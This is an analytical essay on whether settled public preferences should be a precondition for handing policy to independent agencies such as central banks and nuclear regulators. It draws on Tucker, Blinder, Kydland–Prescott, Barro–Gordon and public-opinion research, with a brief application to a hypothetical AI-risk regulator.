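# Settled public preferences as a precondition for delegating policy to independent agencies

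## Independent agencies and the conditions for creating them

An independent agency is a public body with legal powers, a set goal, and legal protection from day-to-day direction by elected politicians. Central banks are the best-known examples. The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, moves interest rates to keep prices stable and employment high, and neither the president nor a congressional committee can order it to cut rates before an election. Some safety regulators have a similar design. Congress set up the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 to license reactors and oversee their safety. Five commissioners with fixed terms run the agency, and the statute lets the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, not for disagreements over policy.

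Voters cannot elect or remove the officials who run independent agencies. In his book *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked when a democracy may rightly create such agencies. Part of his answer, which may be called the settled-preferences condition, is that a goal should go to an independent agency only if public preferences about it are settled, meaning broadly shared, stable over time and specific enough to guide the agency.

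### Delegation, insulation and the choice of goal

Elected politicians delegate when they transfer decision-making power to another body, whether or not the law insulates that body from them. Delegation is common. For example, a minister who leaves planning appeals to civil servants has delegated them, though the minister may be free to take a case back the next day. Insulation is legal protection from political direction. *Unelected Power* (Tucker 2018), a lecture with the same title as the book, gives three features of an insulated agency: it controls its own policy instruments, its policymakers have job security, and its budget does not depend on a yearly political vote.

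By that measure, many American agencies that are called independent fall short. Tucker counts neither the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with competition and consumer protection, as fully independent, because Congress votes on their funding each year. The Federal Reserve meets the standard, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission probably does not, since Congress also appropriates its budget every year, even though licence fees repay most of the money. Agencies differ in how insulated they are, and Tucker thinks these differences rarely follow from any principle.

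In the United States, Congress can no longer protect most agency heads from dismissal at will. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress may not give FTC commissioners this protection, and it overruled the 1935 precedent that had supported such protections. Its reasoning covers agencies that exercise executive power, for instance by issuing binding rules or suing in federal court. The president can therefore probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reported that the dissenting justices expected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to be among them.

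On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors by five votes to four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), this was the only exception as of July 2026. The Court based the exception on the Federal Reserve's historical roots in the national banks of the founding era. Whether Americans agree about inflation played no part in the decision. An American AI regulator with power to bind companies would have no such predecessor. Congress could still slow presidential control of a commission by requiring a quorum or a supermajority for its decisions, and the Court left room for independent bodies that only investigate and inform Congress. These limits don't apply to other countries, and Britain has several regulators that meet Tucker's definition, including those for financial conduct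 and communications.

An agency has goal independence if it can choose the aim of policy, and instrument independence if it can choose only how to pursue an aim that somebody else has set. *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, on the economics blog Money and Banking, points out that Tucker's independent agencies have only instrument independence, since the law fixes the goal and the agency's decisions within it stand. The Federal Reserve, for example, may decide what interest rate will keep inflation down, but it may not abandon the aim of controlling inflation.

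In practice, the line between setting goals and pursuing them is less clear. Congress gave the Federal Reserve two goals, stable prices and maximum employment, and did not rank them. Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of its board, conceded that two Fed policymakers with identical forecasts could reach different decisions because they give different moral weight to unemployment and inflation. Vague statutes blur the line further, because they leave agencies to settle part of their own goals, whether or not legislators intended this. Tucker's lecture gives examples from American law, such as the requirements that utility charges be "just and reasonable" and that limits on air pollution leave an "adequate margin of safety".

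### Why expertise does not justify insulation

Tucker's case for demanding a justification begins with the premise that every part of government eventually fails, occasionally on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis. Elections let people punish the government of the day without losing faith in the system of government. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review drawn from the book, he observes that people have no such way to punish unelected officials. He fears that they will slowly lose trust in government itself. The Supreme Court majority in *Slaughter* similarly worried that when Congress disperses power, it also disperses responsibility, and the public no longer knows whom to blame. It concluded that the president must be able to dismiss the officials. Tucker thinks insulation can be legitimate, but only under conditions strict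 enough to make up for the lack of a vote.

The question of when to create independent agencies matters more now that there are more of them. In *Unelected Power*, the record of an event at the London policy institute Chatham House, Tucker dates the American build-up from the end of the nineteenth century, with a large push in the 1930s. He dates the British one from the 1990s, when it became fashionable among senior civil servants to move functions from ministers to agencies. The abstract of another of his talks, from the ANU Crawford School in Australia, mentions better results, the complexity of modern life and supervision by the courts as arguments used to defend the trend. Tucker thinks judicial supervision is not enough, because a judge can stop an agency from breaking the law but cannot supply the democratic consent that the agency lacked in the first place.

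The appeal to complexity is more familiar and usually takes the form of an appeal to expertise. American reformers of the Progressive Era and the New Deal often argued that modern government is technical, so technicians should run it. Tucker replies that expertise is necessary, but experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. A nuclear engineer can estimate how often a given reactor design will suffer a meltdown. A minister can then grant or refuse the licence, and if the advice is public, everyone can see when the minister has ignored it.

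No minister has time to read thousands of licence applications, which is a good reason to delegate the work. It is not a reason to insulate the decisions from ministers, because civil servants can process the applications under a minister who keeps the power to overrule them. Large parts of government already work this way. Political appointees set the aims and permanent officials carry them out, with some slippage, as Philip Wallach noted in his review of Tucker's book in The American Interest.

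Tucker argues that insulating an agency from politics can make a commitment credible, so that others believe the government will keep to a policy even when it becomes tempting to break it. Officials who do not have to win the next election can hold to a course that politicians would be tempted to abandon. But nearly every part of government has trouble keeping its promises, so if that trouble were enough to justify insulation, it would justify insulating almost everything.

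### Two forerunners

In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), Blinder compared his time at the White House, where talk of any policy soon turned to how voters would react, with his time at the Federal Reserve, where such talk was considered bad manners. He gave the usual defence of central bank independence: the work is somewhat technical, its effects are slow, and the pain of fighting inflation comes before the benefit. He argued that the same could be said of tax policy, health policy and the ozone layer, and suggested that other fields might gain some independence too.

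His example was an independent tax authority, which he described "without necessarily advocating" it. Congress would decide what to tax, which activities to encourage and how to divide the burden between rich and poor. Appointed professionals would then design a tax code to meet those goals. They would either have limited powers of their own or submit the code to Congress to accept or reject as a whole. Alesina and Tabellini, two economists who study the choice between bureaucrats and politicians, cite a similar 1999 proposal from the Business Council of Australia for an independent body to set tax policy within limits fixed by the legislature.

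Blinder thought politicians should decide moral questions such as abortion and capital punishment, whatever their scientific aspects. He also saw a dilemma in policies that create identifiable winners and losers. Lobbying does the most damage to these policies, which favours delegating them to experts, but they also require the most value judgements, which favours leaving them to politicians. So Tucker overstates Blinder's position when he treats the essay as a proposal to delegate "pretty much everything".

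Blinder and Tucker differ more deeply over the consent that delegation requires. Blinder considered it democratic to insulate the Federal Reserve because Congress voted to do so, sets the Fed's goals and can take the power back. He also wanted politicians to appoint the Fed's leaders and those leaders to explain their decisions, but he did not require broad public agreement on the goals. Tucker wants a legislative vote backed by agreement across the parties and the public.

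Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who wrote on European regulation in the 1990s, proposed a different test, based on the kind of policy involved. He used the term "non-majoritarian institutions" for public bodies designed not to answer directly to voters or elected politicians. He thought they were legitimate where policy aims at efficiency, so that in principle everyone can gain, but that majorities should decide whether to take from one group to give to another. Tucker's fifth criterion includes much of this test.

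### Tucker's seven criteria

The book's appendix, which Money and Banking reprints, allows a legislature to entrust a policy to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if seven things hold. In paraphrase:

1. The legislature can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable, and they concern a major social cost.
3. Government has a problem committing credibly to a settled policy.
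4. There is good reason to expect the policy instruments to work, and a community of experts exists outside the agency.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that materially shift political power.
6. The legislature's committees are able to oversee how the agency does its job and, separately, whether the whole arrangement is working.
7. The society can confer enough esteem on the agency's policymakers to bind them to the goal.

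The last item matters because officials with secure jobs don't face elections, so their reputation is the main thing they stand to lose if they depart from the mandate. This is also why the fourth criterion includes outside experts to judge the agency's performance and suggest improvements.

Readers disagree about how strict the list is. Money and Banking treats the criteria as necessary and sufficient. Wallach reads them as best practice for legislators, who will go on delegating whatever theorists think, and he doubts that many agencies satisfy them. The words "only if" favour the stricter reading, at least as to necessity. But Tucker's lecture suggests that if an existing agency could meet the principles and does not, it has a legitimacy problem that reform can fix. If it never could, he sees no remedy for the problem and considers political control the sensible arrangement. He also thinks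 that leaving a policy with politicians when it could satisfy the principles misses a chance to make people better off.

The second and fifth criteria are easy to confuse because both keep contested matters away from unelected officials. The second concerns whether voters and parties want the same thing and will go on wanting it. Tucker contrasts financial stability with environmental policy. Nobody seriously calls for more banking crises, whereas his Regulatory Review essay describes the constituency for environmental policy as "fractured". The fifth criterion concerns the choices officials will have to make under the agency's mandate. Tucker's examples are tax and social security, where almost any decision leaves some people richer and others poorer.

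A policy can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a divided parliament passes, by a single vote, a law that caps a pollutant at an exact tonnage and has an agency issue permits by a fixed formula. This arrangement fails the second criterion because half the country wants the cap gone, but it passes the fifth because the agency has no large value choice left to make. Now suppose almost everyone agrees, year after year, that a public health service should provide the best care its budget allows, and parliament hands that goal to an agency. This passes the second criterion but fails the fifth, because the agency must still decide how to weigh a few more months for a dying patient against a hip replacement for someone else.

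The two problems also have different remedies. If a mandate leaves a big value choice open, legislators can make the choice themselves and write it into the statute, but they cannot create public agreement by passing a law. They may be tempted to fake agreement by keeping goals vague, since people agree most readily on vague goals. Everyone wants reactors to be safe, for example. But vaguer wording leaves more for the agency to decide, so a policy can appear to meet the second criterion by leaving the disagreement to the agency, which violates the fifth. Wallach makes this complaint about the US housing finance regulator, which must extend home ownership, limit risk and protect financial stability all at once.

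A body created to limit catastrophic AI risk, roughly the chance that AI causes mass death or harm on a comparable scale, would face the same difficulty. People can easily agree that the risk should be low. It is much harder to agree on how low it should be and which benefits to give up to keep it there, and the body could not set a limit without some answer. Is Tucker right that public agreement must come before insulation, when Blinder was content with a vote of Congress? And has the public agreed on a level of AI risk it will accept, or would an agency that picked the level be making a decision that belongs to elected politicians?

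## Why commitment to a goal requires agreement on the goal

Tucker's reason for insulating an agency is that insulation can make a commitment credible. His demand for public agreement follows from that reason, by an argument with four premises:

1. On some policies, elected politicians will be tempted to abandon a goal that the public wants, and everyone ends up worse off because people expect them to give in.
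2. Officials who don't depend on the next election can resist the temptation, so insulating them makes the commitment believable.
3. Keeping the commitment serves the public only while the public goes on wanting the goal.
4. If the public is divided over the goal, or comes to reject it, insulation protects one group's aim from everybody else.

Therefore, the need for credible commitment justifies insulation only when the public agrees on a goal and will probably go on wanting it.

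Economists worked out the first premise in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with inflation as their example. The fourth premise is the weakest, because a divided public may still gain if an agency commits to a compromise.

### Why a well-meaning government breaks its word

A policy is time-inconsistent when a government does best to announce it and then to drop it once people have acted on the announcement. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. Suppose everyone would prefer that nobody built houses there, and the government declares that it will never pay for dams or levees to protect them. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are built, the government will do best to protect them. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an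 invention exists, society does best to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expect that have little reason to invent.

The government in these examples is honest and weighs all the future effects of its decision. But it decides after the houses are built, and nothing makes it consider that people built them because they foresaw what it would do.

Kydland and Prescott also assumed an "agreed-upon, fixed social objective function", meaning a single ranking of outcomes for the whole society. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explained that their result was striking because their model produced bad policy even though households were identical and the government wanted only to make them better off. Bad policy would be no surprise if citizens had conflicting goals or the government were greedy.

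They assumed agreement to isolate the problem of broken promises. They did not show that commitment helps only where people agree, so anyone who uses their result to defend Tucker's principle has to argue for that separately. The assumption may not hold even for monetary policy. The 1983 article *Rules vs. Discretion* objected that monetary policy had no agreed objective, since politics both determines the objective and changes it.

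The temptation also varies from task to task. Money and Banking sees no serious problem of time inconsistency in the traditional work of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was to make companies disclose their finances and to punish fraud. The temptation is stronger in preventing financial crises. Tucker gives the example of a government that lets a boom in asset prices continue because voters feel richer and can borrow more easily.

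Stokey gives another reason for binding governments that doesn't depend on time inconsistency, which is that some governments are incompetent, greedy or short-sighted. She suspects that incompetence and pressure from special interests cause more of the biggest policy blunders than time inconsistency does. In her model, farsighted and short-sighted governments take office at random. If the short-sighted kind is likely enough, a simple rule does better than letting each government choose its own policy. But this argument also requires agreement on the goal, because a government that lets inflation rise may be short-sighted, or it may represent voters who mind inflation less.

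### Giving in and changing one's mind

A woman who has sworn off cigarettes but smokes one at a party has given in to temptation. If she instead reads about the risks, decides that the pleasure is worth them and still thinks so a year later, she has changed her mind. A friend who hides her cigarettes helps her if she is giving in to temptation, but interferes if she has changed her mind. The friend may not be able to tell the difference at the time, because people who give in often persuade themselves that one more cigarette will do no harm.

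The classic example of self-binding is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the sirens sing and had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not swim to his death. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, explains that Ulysses remains in charge of himself because he is clear-headed when he gives the order and knows that the song will later overpower his judgement. His instructions are also exact, so the crew carry out his will and not their own.

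The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose objections Kis sets out, thinks that neither condition holds in politics. Citizens disagree persistently and in good faith. When a later majority rejects what an earlier one wrote into a constitution, opinion has changed, and Waldron sees no reason to call the earlier opinion the people's real one and the later opinion a lapse. Public panics are short, so a compulsory delay before the vote would deal with them and still leave the majority in charge. He adds that judges, unlike Ulysses's crew, have to interpret abstract principles. His objections are to courts' power to strike down laws, but they apply equally to an agency with a vague mandate.

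Kis accepts both differences but denies that they rule out self-binding. Even rational people who disagree need a decision procedure, and they have to protect it from easy change, or the losing side would reopen it after every defeat. Some procedures are also more likely than others to reach correct decisions. A community can therefore have good reason to bind itself to a procedure, including one that relies on officials' independent judgement, without first agreeing on what the officials should decide. He points out that Waldron's objections would also condemn elected parliaments, since their members don't take instructions from voters either.

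If Kis is right, agreement on who decides can substitute for agreement on the goal. That view is closer to Blinder's position than to Tucker's. But Kis assumes in his reply that there is a correct answer, and that one procedure is more likely to reach it than another. This is plausible for a technical forecast, and perhaps for human rights, the subject he had in mind. It is less plausible for deciding how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation, since two people can know all the same facts and still want different things.

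The distinction between giving in to temptation and changing one's mind matters for safety as well as for inflation. A government that waives a reactor inspection to keep electricity cheap before an election has probably given in to temptation. But if a country debates nuclear risk for years and then votes for looser limits in two successive elections, it has changed its mind. A well-insulated regulator with a fixed safety goal would resist the looser limits as firmly as it resisted the waiver.

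### Two citizens and an inflation target

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the problem of inflation into a simple model. They took the policymaker's objective from a single "representative" citizen, so disagreement could not arise. A common variant of their model, with two citizens in place of one, makes it possible to see what disagreement does to the case for commitment. Each citizen's loss is

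½(π − π\*)² + (λ/2)(π − πᵉ − k)²

Here π is inflation, π\* is the rate the citizen wants, and πᵉ is the rate people expected when they agreed their wages. The first term is the harm from missing the preferred rate. The second term reflects the benefit of surprise inflation. When prices rise faster than people expected, real wages fall, so firms hire more and unemployment falls. The citizen would like a surprise of k percentage points, and λ measures how much she minds not getting it. Let λ be 0.5 and k be 2.

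Suppose first that both citizens want 2% inflation, the government promises 2%, and everyone believes it. A little more inflation would then do almost no harm, because inflation is already at the preferred rate, while the surprise would lower unemployment. The government does best to let inflation reach about 2.7%, which reduces each citizen's loss from 1 to 0.67. The temptation arises because taxes and other distortions already keep employment lower than people would like. As Barro and Gordon stress, it does not come from any oddity in the policymaker's tastes.

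But people can foresee this, so they expect more inflation and build it into their wages. Expectations rise until the government no longer gains by exceeding them, which happens when inflation reaches π\* + λk, or 3%. Inflation is then no longer a surprise, so it doesn't raise employment, and each citizen's loss is 1.5. An agency committed to 2% removes the extra inflation and cuts the joint loss from 3 to 2.

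Now suppose the second citizen wants 5%, perhaps because higher inflation in normal times would leave more room to cut interest rates in a recession. Politicians aim for the midpoint, 3.5%. The temptation is the same as before, so they end up with 4.5%.

| What the citizens want | Who decides | Inflation | First citizen's loss | Second citizen's loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want 2% | Politicians | 3% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
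| Both want 2% | Agency committed to 2% | 2% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2% and 5% | Politicians aiming at 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.125 | 1.125 | 5.25 |
| 2% and 5% | Agency committed to 2% | 2% | 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 2% and 5% | Agency committed to 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.125 | 2.125 | 4.25 |

An agency committed to 2% now raises the joint loss by 1.25. It keeps its promise, but doing so benefits the first citizen at the second's expense, which is the problem described in the fourth premise. An agency committed to 3.5% lowers the joint loss by 1, the same reduction as when the citizens agreed. Any target less than one point away from 3.5% does better than the politicians. The model therefore gives a strong reason to care which target the agency gets, but no reason to delay delegation until everyone wants the same one, so the fourth premise is too strong as stated.

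Agreement still makes a difference. When both citizens wanted 2%, the agency made both better off. Under the compromise target, the citizen who wants 5% loses 2.125 instead of 1.125. She did better under the politicians, because their inability to keep promises pushed inflation towards the rate she wanted. No target could help both citizens, since inflation under the politicians, 4.5%, already lies between the rates they want.

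Less disagreement would change this. If one citizen wanted 3% and the other 4%, politicians would still deliver 4.5%. Both would find that too high and would prefer any target between 3.5% and 4.5%. So people can all have a reason to accept the agency without agreeing exactly, as long as their disagreement is small compared with the damage that the temptation does. With these numbers, the two citizens' preferences must be less than two points apart.

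The compromise's good result depends on some generous assumptions. Adding up the losses treats a unit of loss as equally important for both citizens. The example also assumes a midpoint, which a choice between permitting and banning something may not have. Finally, it assumes that elected politicians pick the compromise, much as the British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target. An agency that picked its own target would have to decide how much each citizen's losses count.

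Even where people agree, a government may be able to keep some promises without an agency. In Barro and Gordon's model, a government that breaks its promise loses the public's trust for one period and faces higher inflation. If the promise was zero inflation, this later loss equals the gain from cheating, so a government that discounts the future will break it, though it can keep a less ambitious promise. The more heavily the government discounts the future, the closer inflation comes to the rate it would reach without any commitment. This strengthens the case for insulation, since a politician close to an election probably discounts the future more than an official with a long term does.

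### Preferences that may change

The citizens in the example know what they want and don't change their minds. Suppose instead that both want 2% now but may both want 5% later. If they do, politicians will deliver 6%, for a joint loss of 3, while an agency still tied to 2% will cause a joint loss of 11. The agency adds 8 to their joint loss if they change their minds and reduces it by only 1 if they don't. It is worth having only if the chance of a change is below one in nine.

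A legislature can reduce this problem by keeping the power to revise the target. But a government that can raise the target just before an election faces the same temptation that delegation was meant to remove, so revision has to be slow or public enough to discourage it from doing so.

Alesina and Tabellini (2008), in *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, reached a similar conclusion about policy in general. They found that politicians are the better choice when society's preferences are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, when policies have to fit together, or when losers need compensation. Bureaucrats are better when time inconsistency or short-termism is a problem, or when vested interests have a lot at stake. This partly supports Tucker, but Tucker makes stable preferences a requirement, while Alesina and Tabellini treat uncertain preferences as one consideration among several. On their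 approach, a serious enough commitment problem could justify insulation even if the public might change its mind.

Their companion paper, *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), examines redistribution. It finds that whether politicians or bureaucrats should handle redistribution is ambiguous and depends on how the bureaucrat can be instructed. Politicians prefer to keep the task in either case, so the fact that elected politicians everywhere control tax policy is weak evidence that they should.

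### Officials who need not please the majority

Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), defended unaccountable officials without relying on commitment. In their model, an official chooses between two actions and knows which is better for the voters, who can only guess. A "politician" faces re-election and a "judge" does not, and Maskin and Tirole apply most of their claims about judges to appointed bureaucrats with secure jobs. Only some officials share the voters' aims. A politician who badly wants to stay in office will pander, choosing the popular action even when she knows it is wrong.

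Suppose the voters' guess is right 60% of the time and 80% of officials share their aims. Over two decisions, referendums will get 1.2 right on average and a judge will get 1.6. A pandering politician will get 1.4, because she follows the voters on the first decision and her own judgement on the second, when she has no further election to win. A politician who cares more about the decision than about her job will get 1.63, slightly more than the judge, because she does not pander and the election gives voters a chance to remove officials with the wrong aims.

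Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions may suit unaccountable officials, especially if voters are slow to learn whether a decision was right. They would give the most important decisions to politicians, who are more likely to put their legacy ahead of keeping their jobs when the stakes are high. They also observe that voters tend to be familiar with questions of basic values, and in their model this familiarity strengthens the case for letting voters decide.

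In this part of the model, all voters would want the same action if they knew the facts, or at least serving the median voter serves everyone. The judge's advantage is knowing how to get voters what they want. Like Tucker's argument, this one assumes a shared aim.

Maskin and Tirole then dropped the assumption, and the result goes against a strict reading of Tucker. They supposed that a majority always wants one action, a minority always wants the other, and the majority's choice sometimes does the minority serious harm. If such harm is likely or severe enough, judges do better than politicians or referendums. Suppose the majority's choice is equally likely to bring society a gain of 1 or, by hurting the minority, a net loss of 2, while the minority's choice brings neither. Referendums then lose 0.5 on average. If half of all judges balance the two groups' interests and a quarter side with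 each group, judges gain 0.125 on average. If no judge is impartial and half side with each group, judges lose 0.25 on average.

This is a good argument for courts that protect constitutional rights, and Maskin and Tirole read the US Constitution in this way. It is a weaker argument for independent agencies, because an agency with a contested goal can impose burdens of its own, while a court that upholds a right mostly blocks what the majority wants to do. The argument also depends on having enough impartial officials, and people who disagree about the goal will probably disagree about who is impartial. Maskin and Tirole conclude that unaccountable officials should have less discretion than elected ones.

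### Insulation as entrenchment

These models are meant to show when insulation would benefit the public. Some political scientists instead explain insulation by how it benefits the people who create the agency. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), Terry Moe described the design of an agency as a continuation of the fight over policy. The winners have to defend their agency from attack, and their opponents look for ways to hamper it and open it to outside control. Presidents try to align it with their own priorities.

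Murray Horn, in *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995), attributed the winners' behaviour to a problem of timing. Legislators are often rewarded soon after they pass a law, but the constituents who wanted it have to wait for the benefits, and a later majority may repeal it first. Constituents who look ahead will offer less for a law that may not last, so legislators protect the agency from future legislatures. According to *Murray Horn Revisited*, Horn thought that the legislators best able to reassure constituents in this way were also the most likely to stay in power.

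Feinstein and Nou's *Strategic Subdelegation* found evidence of the same motive inside American agencies. Political appointees give more power to civil servants whose views are close to their own, particularly in the last months before the other party takes over. Because the data concern transfers of power within agencies, they show that officials try to entrench their views, but not that legislatures create independent agencies for that reason.

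Horn's legislators also make a credible commitment, but to their supporters rather than to the public as a whole. Both kinds of commitment use the same legal tools, and a coalition that wants to entrench a contested policy can also describe its opponents' wishes as a temptation to resist. Tucker's principle is useful in practice because public agreement on the goal helps to tell the two apart. Insulation stops a future opposition government from lapsing from a goal it shares, but if that government rejects the goal, insulation stops it from carrying out the policy it was elected on.

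Entrenchment also weakens Blinder's view that a vote of Congress is sufficient consent. A party most needs to protect a policy that its rivals would repeal. Legislatures may therefore be most eager to insulate agencies where the public is most divided, and a vote to do so is poor evidence of wider agreement.

Agencies with contested goals can still be useful as compromises. *From classical to progressive liberalism* traces early American regulatory agencies to a bargain between populists and liberal reformers in the late nineteenth century. Both groups could gain from regulating business, but the liberals feared that regulating by statute would strengthen working-class movements and lead to more radical reforms. Agencies staffed by educated urban professionals reduced that danger, so the liberals could accept regulation. A rule against delegating contested goals might have prevented the bargain.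 But the agencies appealed to the liberals because they gave more power to people like themselves, which is the kind of shift Tucker's fifth criterion is meant to rule out.

Disagreement also threatens the second premise, that insulating an agency from politics makes its commitment believable. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 crisis and let it draw its money from the Federal Reserve, so its funding did not depend on a yearly vote. Tucker considers the bureau an example of excessive delegation, and Money and Banking describes its work as intensely sensitive politically. After the 2016 election, the president's budget director became its acting head, and its policy changed sharply. If half the country rejects an agency's goal, the agency may keep its course only until that half wins an election, and lenders who expect this have little reason to plan around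 its rules.

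## What makes a public preference settled

Tucker gives examples of settled preferences, such as the wish to avoid banking crises, but no way to measure them. A preference isn't settled just because nobody openly opposes it. Nobody opposes preventing plane crashes, but people may still disagree about how much to add to ticket prices to prevent one.

A preference can be settled in at least five respects:

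1. It is broad if large majorities hold it in every major party and social group.
2. It is stable if it stays much the same for years, through elections and accidents.
3. It is specific if an official could use it to choose between two real policies.
4. It survives costs if people still hold it once they know what they would have to give up.
5. It survives argument if people still hold it after hearing good information and the best case against it.

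Tucker already asks for broad, stable support for a specific goal. He also wants a public debate first, but he doesn't say that the support must survive it. It matters whether support holds up against argument and awareness of the burdens involved, because an agency will impose those burdens for years. People who had never thought about them may turn against the goal once they bear them, and by then the agency's independence will make it hard to change course.

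A preference can be stable without being widely shared. Americans are deeply divided about abortion, but Zaller (2012) writes in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that their answers to survey questions about it are steadier than their answers on most subjects. There is also no obvious threshold for how large a majority to require, or for how many years it should last. Both should probably depend on how hard it would be to abolish the agency or change its mandate.

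### A direction, a trade-off and a number

People who say they agree about a risk may mean that they all want less of it, that they would give up the same amount of benefit for a given reduction, or that they want the same limit, such as one chance in 10,000 a year. The limit a person prefers depends on both the trade-off she would accept and what she believes safety costs, so two people who value lives and money identically may still choose different limits.

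Even in Tucker's model case, financial stability, the agreement covers only the direction of policy. American law does not specify how resilient the financial system should be, as Money and Banking notes. Tucker has suggested that the law could limit the expected frequency of crises on the scale of 2008, and the blog has proposed a measure based on how much national output is at risk. Since more resilience may have long-run costs, Tucker wants elected politicians to choose or approve the level.

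Suppose a pollster asks 100 citizens for the highest yearly risk of disaster they would accept from an industry. Forty accept none, 35 accept 1 in 10,000 and 25 accept 1 in 100. If the industry now runs a risk of 1 in 50, all 100 want less. They might unanimously support an agency to reduce the risk, but the agency could not infer from that support how far to reduce it.

The median answer is 1 in 10,000. If the citizens line up from most to least cautious, the two in the middle both give it. If people vote for the option nearer to their own, it also beats both alternatives, a ban by 60 to 40 and a limit of 1 in 100 by 75 to 25. Elections might produce the same result. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) describes a line of theory, begun by the economist Harold Hotelling in 1929, in which two parties competing for votes both move to the median position.

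Yet 65 of the 100 citizens would not choose 1 in 10,000 themselves. Forty think it allows too much risk, and 25 think it gives up too much benefit. Other ways of combining the answers produce other limits. The most common answer is zero, while the average is about 1 in 400, because the 25 least cautious citizens dominate it. An official could defend any of these as what the public wants. The median would also drop to zero, and the industry would have to close, if just 11 of the 35 people in the middle decided on reflection that they accept no risk.

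Parliament could still adopt 1 in 10,000 as a compromise, and the vote would give the limit some authority. Committing to a compromise may be worthwhile, as in the inflation example, but both sides gain only if their targets are close together. Here one group wants a ban while another would accept 100 times the median risk, so both would have reason to reopen the question after the next election.

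### Do people have stable opinions?

The example assumes that each citizen has an answer and would repeat it next year. Converse (1964) gave reasons to doubt this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. He used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Answers from the first and second interviews were also equally good predictors of answers from the third. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second interview would have predicted the third better than the first did.

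In Converse's model, a hard core of people have fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random. People who answer at random match their earlier answer half the time, so a match rate of 13 in 20 would imply a hard core of about 30%. The model fitted one question almost perfectly, on the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who really were changing their minds. He called the people with real opinions on an issue its "issue public". None of the eight issue publics he examined included a clear majority of the electorate, and the one for housing and power included less than 20%.

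The political scientist Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that most people's opinions are steady and that imprecise survey questions make them look unstable. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, described the dispute as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions", and proposed instead that people hold conflicting views. Interviewers asked Americans about three policies, including the level of government services, and recorded what went through people's minds as they answered. A month later the interviewers repeated the questions. Nearly everybody had something relevant to say, and over the two interviews about two-thirds of people gave reasons on both sides of an issue.

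Zaller later built this into a theory of how people answer surveys. They respond with whatever considerations come to mind first, so a man who likes public services and hates taxes may favour spending cuts when his tax return is due and oppose them after a news report about teachers losing their jobs. In a survey that asked 1,352 Americans about government services in 1990 and again in 1992, 22% chose the same point on a seven-point scale both times. Another 32% moved but stayed on the same side or near the middle. The rest changed direction or had no opinion in at least one interview. Some of this instability comes from the survey questions, and Zaller accepts that opinions look substantially more stable when researchers average the answers to many questions.

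Public opinion as a whole is much steadier than the opinions of individuals. Page and Shapiro collected 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked at least twice between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, the share of people giving each answer changed by less than six percentage points. Of the 173 questions asked often enough to reveal quick reversals, only 18% showed any. Page and Shapiro's *The Rational Public* (1992) argues that collective opinion is coherent and reflects stable values that most Americans share.

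These findings are compatible with Converse's. Suppose 20% of people firmly favour a policy, 10% firmly oppose it and the other 70% toss a coin. Every poll will find about 55% in favour, so a steady total does not prove that most people have a view. Page and Shapiro answer that many real majorities are lopsided, which coin-tossing would not produce. This argument works if the undecided answer at random, because a majority of 80% is then possible only when at least 60% of people are firmly in favour. But a word such as "safety" in the question may push most of the undecided the same way, and then their answers no longer cancel out.

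Opinion on unfamiliar subjects may also be steady only because the people voters trust agree with one another. Page and Shapiro linked very large changes in opinion to what experts and commentators had said in the news, and feared that some of this information was systematically biased. Zaller thinks the evidence is stronger than ever that presidents can lead their own supporters on major issues, although those supporters give the opinions they adopt this way little weight when they vote. He also thinks his 1992 book neglected opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes.

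Most of the questions in this dispute asked people whether they favoured or opposed a policy, or wanted more or less of something. Steady, lopsided answers are decent evidence that a public agrees on a direction, but they provide little evidence of where it would set a limit.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Pollsters could ask about trade-offs and limits directly, but the answers depend heavily on the form of the question. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews an experiment about two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote that the more effective programme would have to cost $40 million would presumably not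 choose it at its stated cost of $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the second set of answers favoured the more effective programme.

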